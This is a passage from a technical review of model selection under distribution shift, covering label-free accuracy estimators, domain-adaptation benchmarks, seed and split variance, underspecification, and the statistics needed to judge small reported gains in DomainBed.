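One variant, proxy risk, trains a second "check" model to disagree with the candidate on target inputs while still doing well on the source and matching the domains' features. If such a model exists, the candidate's predictions are suspect. This takes another training run for every checkpoint, so Musgrave and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. A variant that takes less compute measures how often each candidate agrees with an ensemble of all the candidates, but if most candidates make the same error, that error raises their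 scores.

### Why a good estimate can rank models badly

ATC can estimate accuracy quite closely. In one synthetic-shift test on heart images, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that ATC's estimates were off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 15.1 for the model's average confidence. Estimates this close are useful for telling whether a model is roughly 60% or 90% accurate. However, ATC's average error rose to 18.8 points when it used a different confidence measure, energy.

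An error of 3.2 points is still large compared with the difference between two good candidates. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, their standard deviation is about 4 points. If they are also independent between candidates, ATC would rank the better of two candidates first only 57% of the time when their true accuracies differ by 1 point, and 96% of the time when they differ by 10 points.

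Newer estimators face the same difficulty, and their accuracy varies with the shift. *ALSA* (2025) reports two versions of a method based on a network's logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, one of the two has an average error of 0.6 points, compared with 4.6 for ATC. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its error is 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 for ATC.

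Many tests of these scores also measure something other than how well they rank models. One part of *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) runs a single trained classifier on many test sets and checks whether 12 scores track its accuracy. A score that detects blurry images could do well in that test, but detecting blur does not help to choose between candidate models that all see the same blurry images.

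A score can have a high rank correlation with target accuracy and still choose a bad checkpoint, so Musgrave and colleagues give more weight to checkpoints that rank high by either score or target accuracy. A checkpoint gets a quarter of the maximum weight if the higher of its two relative ranks is 0.5. On the Office-Home task of adapting from real images to art, entropy has an ordinary rank correlation of 0.85 but a weighted one of only 0.25. Checkpoints with target accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same entropy. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on brain scans, comparing ClassAMI with InfoMax, which rewards confident and varied predictions. ClassAMI had the higher rank correlation (0.24 against 0.16), but the checkpoint it chose was 2.2 points less accurate.

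Choosing the highest score makes these errors worse, just as choosing the highest measured accuracy does. This is particularly likely when training optimises something close to the score. For example, training a network to make confident, varied predictions can improve its entropy or nuclear norm score without making more predictions correct.

### Comparisons with source accuracy

None of these scores reliably beats source accuracy in the available comparisons, though some beat it on particular shifts. For ordinary ERM models, the test by Vedantam and colleagues comes closest to the choice that domain generalization requires. They used half of each target's data to calculate the scores and the other half to measure error. Fisher alignment, one of the scores, compares which parameters most affect the outputs on source and target inputs. The table shows rank correlations with target error.

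| Dataset | Source validation error | Entropy on target inputs | Fisher alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 0.744 | 0.853 | 0.585 |
| VLCS | 0.625 | 0.557 | 0.368 |
| PACS | 0.732 | 0.662 | 0.212 |

Averaged over all training conditions, the correlation is 0.734 for entropy, 0.712 for source error, and only 0.283 for the best version of MMD, the discrepancy measure. Entropy's small lead over source error comes entirely from Rotated MNIST, and part of it may not help with selection. Vedantam and colleagues explain that a model trained on rotations from 30 to 75 degrees has the same source error whether the target is 0 or 15 degrees, while its entropy reflects that 0 degrees is harder. This helps to predict error across targets but not to choose a model for one of them.

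Combining source error with target entropy gave a more encouraging result. A single formula fitted to all the datasets reached a correlation of 0.777. Replacing entropy with MMD gave 0.560, and replacing it with Fisher alignment gave 0.092, both worse than source error alone. Fitting a separate formula for each training condition raised all three correlations to between 0.73 and 0.83, but fitting those formulas requires target labels.

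The largest comparison for domain adaptation is still that of Musgrave and colleagues (2022). They trained ten adaptation methods, each with 100 hyperparameter settings, on 31 source-target pairs and scored one million checkpoints. For each method, they then identified the score with the highest average weighted correlation across all pairs except the digits pair. Source accuracy was the best score for six of the ten methods. Selecting checkpoints by each method's best score still gave target accuracy 1.7 to 6.3 points below the oracle, depending on the method. These gaps are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best score for each method required target labels.

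Source accuracy had the highest average correlation on Office-31 and Office-Home, where unadapted models average 83% and 63% accuracy on the target. The nuclear norm did best on DomainNet126 and on a shift from plain digits to digits with colourful backgrounds, where unadapted models average 50% and 58%. This suggests that target inputs help more when the shift is large, although four datasets are weak evidence for a general rule. Soft neighbourhood density consistently did worse than all the other scores.

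Source accuracy failed on DomainNet126 because every run started from a model already trained on the source, and source accuracy ranked that starting model first, although it ranked most later checkpoints well. For DANN, it therefore selected models practically identical to the unadapted one and lost all 6.9 points of the oracle's gain. With MCC, ClassAMI kept about 10.6 of the 11.3 points gained from adaptation. A label-free score was clearly worth using there, but that does not show that it would help to choose among ERM runs, none of which has adapted to the target.

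ClassAMI was much less successful on the digits. For MCC, it selected models with 49.9% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 57.6% and the oracle's 69.0%. For another method, it selected models with 24.8% accuracy. For DANN, selecting by source accuracy avoided such a loss by keeping the unadapted model, but it missed checkpoints that reached 92.2%.

DEV did less well in this benchmark than in early tests. Its scores could grow almost without limit, so Musgrave and colleagues added a version, DEVN, that rescales the weights. DEVN beat DEV on Office-31 and Office-Home, but source accuracy beat both. The formula for η that Musgrave and colleagues published lacks the minus sign used by You and colleagues. If their code lacked it too, the correction would have added random error to the scores, and the test would be unfair to the original method.

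The 2026 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues covers 11 medical shifts between hospitals, patient groups and types of scan. It includes 10 adaptation methods, 13 scores and more than 80,000 checkpoints. The oracle averages 84.5%, while checkpoints chosen by the best score for each shift average 78.2%, a loss of 6.4 points when calculated before rounding. Finding the best score for each shift requires target labels, so a user without them should expect a larger loss. On one shift between chest X-ray datasets, the loss ranged from 6.1 to 10.6 points across four network architectures.

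Part of that gap is probably luck, because Xiong and colleagues select the oracle checkpoint on the same target validation images they use to report its accuracy. The brain-scan sets have only around 100 images, so the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 3 points. But the gap averages 7.3 points on the five brain-scan shifts and still averages 5.6 on the other six, where the datasets are much larger, so luck does not seem to explain most of it.

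No score was reliable across these shifts. Within a method, the rank correlation for source error averaged 0.68 on one brain-scan shift and 0.07 on an X-ray shift from children to adults. For one adaptation method, ClassAMI's correlation was 0.53 on brain scans and −0.51 on a shift between two types of eye scan. Choosing between methods was even harder. On one shift, the correlation for source error was 0.57 within a single method, but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the ten checkpoints it ranked highest for each method.

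Agreement with an ensemble is one of the more promising recent scores, but the evidence is thin. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* reports figures for this score of 0.4 on a shift from real images to sketches and 0.9 on wildlife photographs, compared with 0.5 and 9.8 for source accuracy. These figures probably measure the accuracy lost by not choosing the best candidate. If so, ensemble agreement did much better than source accuracy on the wildlife photographs and about the same on the sketches.

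An ensemble can also replace selection. Xiong and colleagues averaged the predictions of the checkpoints chosen by every score for every method, which gave 78.0% and didn't require knowing which score was best. But on one X-ray shift, the ensemble included too many poor checkpoints, so it reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best single choice.

Labelling a few target examples may be a better use of effort. When Xiong and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the target validation images for the other shifts, average accuracy rose to 79.5%. With five brain scans or 1% of the images, it was 74.8%. Both figures are slightly too high because the labelled images were also in the set used to measure accuracy. For doctors, labelling 1% of a large X-ray collection can still mean labelling more than 260 images.

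## Random seeds and data splits compared with reported gains

Many of the differences between methods and selection rules in earlier sections are only one or two percentage points. Retraining the same kind of model can change its target accuracy by that much, so a reported gain means little unless we know how much accuracy varies between repeated runs.

### What a repeat can change

At least four things can vary between two repeats of an experiment:

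- the initial weights, which for a pretrained network means those of the new classification layer;
- the order of the training examples, along with other random steps such as image crops;
- the division of the data into training, validation and test sets;
- the hyperparameter settings that the search happens to draw, and therefore the setting that the rule selects.

A paper that reports results over "three seeds" may have repeated only the first two. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add. When k repeats change only the weights and data order, the true standard error of their average is

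√(σ²_run / k + σ²_split + σ²_search),

but the spread among the repeats shows only the first term. Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 points. Three repeats then suggest a standard error of 0.35 points, when the true figure is 1.0. A thousand repeats would suggest 0.02, and the true figure would still be 0.94. Redrawing everything three times gives a standard error of 0.65, and the spread among the repeats reflects all of it.

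Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their DomainBed experiments with every random choice made anew. They accept error bars that omit the variation from model selection when the aim is to compare each method at its best, but not when the aim is to study model selection itself.

### Models that agree on the source and differ elsewhere

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, changing only the random seed, which set the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set. The models were also tested on HANS, a dataset on which common shortcuts fail. Some of its sentence pairs swap subject and object, so a model has to recognise, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the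 doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

The disagreement was concentrated in one of HANS's six main categories, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Results were reasonably consistent on the other five, but accuracy on this one ranged from 5% to 55%. If the categories count equally, that range alone moves the overall HANS score by about 8 points.

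Source accuracy is little help in choosing among these models. On average, two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples. If the models were right or wrong at random on the examples where they disagreed, the 100 accuracies would have a standard deviation of up to 0.19 points. The actual standard deviation, estimated from the published range, is about 0.24, so much of the variation in source accuracy is probably luck on that particular set of examples.

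The differences on HANS are more than small fluctuations around one solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models that handle these examples fairly well and models that fail on them lie in separate basins of the loss surface, with higher loss between them. If so, averaging the late checkpoints of one run would probably not turn a failing model into a successful one, because those checkpoints likely all lie in the same basin.

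McCoy and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on artificial tasks that showed the same pattern. In one, 50 networks trained to replace symbols all scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but their scores on the most variable of the new test sets ranged from near 0% to over 90%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give the general explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the best model for the source is wrong for the target. Colored MNIST is a structural failure when colour is the better predictor in both source domains. Another example is a skin-cancer model that relies on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious lesions.

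Repeated runs can distinguish structural failure from underspecification. Suppose five models all score 90% on the source. If they score 70%, 70%, 71%, 70% and 69% on the target, the failure looks structural. If they score 55%, 85%, 70%, 62% and 78%, the average loss is still 20 points, but the procedure can evidently produce a good model, and the source data don't distinguish it from the others. Three repeats are plenty for comparing two methods when the failure is structural, as in the first example. In the underspecified example, the average of three repeats has a standard error of about 7 points.

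D'Amour and colleagues ran this kind of test, changing only details that left source accuracy the same, such as the seed, and found underspecification in every application they examined. In practice, the seed becomes another hyperparameter that source validation cannot tune.

Some of the variation between runs matters less than it appears to. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for two sizes of BERT on MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task. It separates the variation on one finite test set from the variation that would remain on unlimited data from the same distribution:

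| Model | Standard deviation on the test set (pp) | Estimated standard deviation on unlimited data (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For BERT-base, only about 7% of the variance in test scores reflects real differences between models. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average test score by 0.09 points. For BERT-large, that share of the variance is about 86%, so repeating a run and keeping the one with the best validation score can help, at least when the domain stays the same.

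These BERT models are small and old by 2026 standards, so their ranges may not hold for current models. But the larger BERT varied more than the smaller one, so a larger model does not guarantee more consistent runs. Zaveri's repeated runs from 2026 also use an older network, ResNet-18.

### The smallest gain that three repeats can detect

An ordinary two-sided t-test at the 5% level treats a difference between two methods as significant if it exceeds

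t · √(SE₁² + SE₂²),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages. With three repeats per method, t is 2.78. If both standard errors are 0.5 points, the difference must exceed 1.96 points. None of the specialised methods in DomainBed has an average lead over ERM that large under any selection rule.

A method whose true gain is exactly 2 points would pass this test only 57% of the time, because its measured gain is sometimes lower. A true gain of 1 point would pass about one time in five. The table shows how more repeats help, for runs with the same spread:

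| Repeats per method | Smallest significant difference (pp) | True gain detected 80% of the time (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The real standard errors in DomainBed differ widely between datasets. These are the figures for CORAL, the method with the highest average, and ERM under source validation:

| Dataset | Standard error, ERM | Standard error, CORAL | Smallest significant difference (pp) | CORAL's lead (pp) |
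|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| PACS | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Office-Home | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| DomainNet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

On TerraIncognita, ERM's average of 46.1% has a 95% interval from about 38% to 54%. That interval includes the source-validated average of every other method in the study, so the ranking on this dataset is close to meaningless.

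CORAL's lead on Office-Home passes the test comfortably. Its lead on DomainNet also passes, but the standard errors are rounded to 0.1, which is too coarse to be sure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report no significant improvement over ERM, probably referring to the averages over all seven datasets. If the datasets are independent, CORAL's average lead of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 0.32. That is right at the threshold, and since CORAL is the best of 13 methods, it is weak evidence by itself.

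### The same benchmark run twice

The July 2020 and 2021 versions of the DomainBed study offer a rough check on these error bars. The later version reran all nine of the original methods on the same datasets. Some source-validated scores changed a great deal (standard errors in brackets):

| Method and dataset | July 2020 | 2021 | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, TerraIncognita | 47.2 (0.4) | 46.1 (1.8) | −1.1 |
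| CORAL, TerraIncognita | 46.4 (0.8) | 47.6 (1.0) | +1.2 |
| Group DRO, TerraIncognita | 47.0 (0.3) | 43.2 (1.1) | −3.8 |
| MMD, TerraIncognita | 49.3 (1.4) | 42.2 (1.6) | −7.1 |
| MMD, DomainNet | 39.4 (0.8) | 23.4 (9.5) | −16.0 |

On TerraIncognita, MMD went from the best of the nine methods to the worst. A paper that used only the first version could have presented MMD as a 2-point improvement over ERM.

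On the five real datasets, 31 of the 45 scores fell and 14 rose, which hints at some systematic change as well as chance. The code may have changed, and the search for DANN did, since the later version also varies the width, depth and dropout of its adversary. The published ranges for MMD and group DRO appear to be the same in both versions. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a range of 0.1 to 10 for group DRO's step size in their table and 0.001 to 0.1 in their example code, so the published ranges do not establish which ranges they searched.

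MMD seems to fail on DomainNet only in some repetitions. Its standard error over three repetitions is 9.5, so if two had the same score, the third would differ by 28.5 points. The average with oracle selection is almost the same, 23.5% with a standard error of 9.4, so the selection method did not cause the failures. Apparently none of the 20 settings worked in the bad repetitions. The score recovered when Yu and colleagues later lowered the range of MMD's penalty.

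Even the standard errors are unreliable with so few repeats. ERM's standard error on TerraIncognita was 0.4 in one version and 1.8 in the other. If the true spread had stayed the same, the two standard errors would still differ by at least this ratio about 9% of the time.

Most results in the benchmark changed less than these examples. The median change on the real datasets was 0.6 points. The rank correlation of the nine methods between the two versions was about 0.9 on Office-Home, 0.8 on PACS and DomainNet, and 0.6 on VLCS, but it was −0.2 on TerraIncognita. So whether a ranking of methods can be trusted depends heavily on the dataset.

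### How selection adds to the noise

Selection can make results vary more than training does. Suppose a search keeps producing two settings with nearly equal source accuracy. On the target, one averages 50% and the other 44%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point across training runs. If source validation picks each setting half the time, the overall standard deviation is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. Researchers who pick one setting and repeat only the training run would report a standard deviation of 1 point.

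ERM on TerraIncognita has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points between repetitions, and much of that probably comes from model selection. The standard error on this dataset, averaged over all 14 methods, is 1.7 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, 1.0 under source validation, and 0.4 under the oracle, which selects from the same trained models as source validation.

The oracle is stable partly because the highest of 20 random values varies only about half as much as a single one. The observed reduction in variation is somewhat larger, so source validation probably adds noise of its own.

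### More seeds do not add target domains

Repeating a run measures how a method performs on the benchmark's own domains. For a prediction about a new domain, the variation between domains matters too. If a method's lead varies between domains with a standard deviation of σ_D and between repeats with a standard deviation of σ_R, its average over D domains with k repeats each has a standard error of

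√( σ_D² / D + σ_R² / (D·k) ).

If the standard deviation is 2 points between domains (σ_D) and 1.2 points between repeats (σ_R), testing on four domains gives a standard error of 1.06 points with three repeats and 1.00 with 100. Testing on 16 domains with three repeats lowers it to 0.53. Extra seeds reduce only the part of the error that comes from variation between repeats, which is already small with three.

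A paired test removes variation that both methods share. The researcher gives both methods the same data split in each repeat, subtracts one score from the other, and tests whether the average difference is zero. But three pairs leave only two degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value of t from 2.78 in an unpaired test to 4.30. If each method's mean has a standard error of 0.5, the smallest significant difference is 1.4 points when the paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, but 3.0 when they are uncorrelated. With three repeats, pairing lowers the smallest significant difference only when the correlation is above about 0.58.

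Resampling over domains includes the variation between domains in the error bar. It treats each domain's lead as one observation, draws with replacement as many domains as the dataset has, and averages their leads, usually repeating this thousands of times. CORAL's leads over ERM on the four PACS domains are +3.6, −0.8, +0.3 and −0.5 points, an average of 0.65. Four domains allow only 256 possible draws, and the middle 95% of their averages run from about −0.65 to +2.6, so the true average lead could easily be zero.

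Even this interval is probably too narrow, because four domains are too few to represent the population well. A t-interval for the same four numbers runs from −2.6 to +3.9. Neither method accounts for the PACS targets sharing most of their source data, or for kinds of domain that the benchmark lacks.

### When a small gain is real

A gain can fail the test on every dataset and still be real. Suppose a method is truly 0.5 points better on each of 22 domains, and the measured leads have independent errors, each with a standard error of 1 point. No single domain would reliably show the gain, but the average lead would have a standard error of 0.21 points, so a gain of 0.5 would usually be significant. Dismissing every gain below 2 points would discard such a method and prevent researchers from combining several small improvements.

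CORAL may be a case of this. Across the 22 targets of the five real datasets in the 2021 results, it beats ERM on 18, ties on one and loses on three. If wins and losses were equally likely and independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. CORAL also had the highest average in July 2020, so its lead in 2021 was not due only to chance in that year's runs. But the earlier results are much weaker, with 14 wins and eight losses, and an average lead over all seven datasets of 0.2 points instead of 0.9. CORAL won on all four Office-Home domains and on five of the six DomainNet domains both times. It therefore probably has a small advantage on those two datasets, but these results do not establish one on new kinds of data.

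A convincing design would fix the method, its search range and its selection rule before anyone sees target results. ERM would get the same search budget and splits. Each repeat would redraw the hyperparameters, splits and initial weights. The analysis would use one average difference between the method and ERM per target domain, and would resample whole datasets as well as the domains within them.

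The number of domains matters most. CORAL's lead varies across the 22 targets with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With that spread, and assuming the domains are independent, it takes about 18 domains to detect a true average gain of 1 point 80% of the time, and about 65 to detect a gain of half a point. The domains should also come from several datasets, because a simple count of wins by dataset can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six datasets, even if one method wins on all of them.
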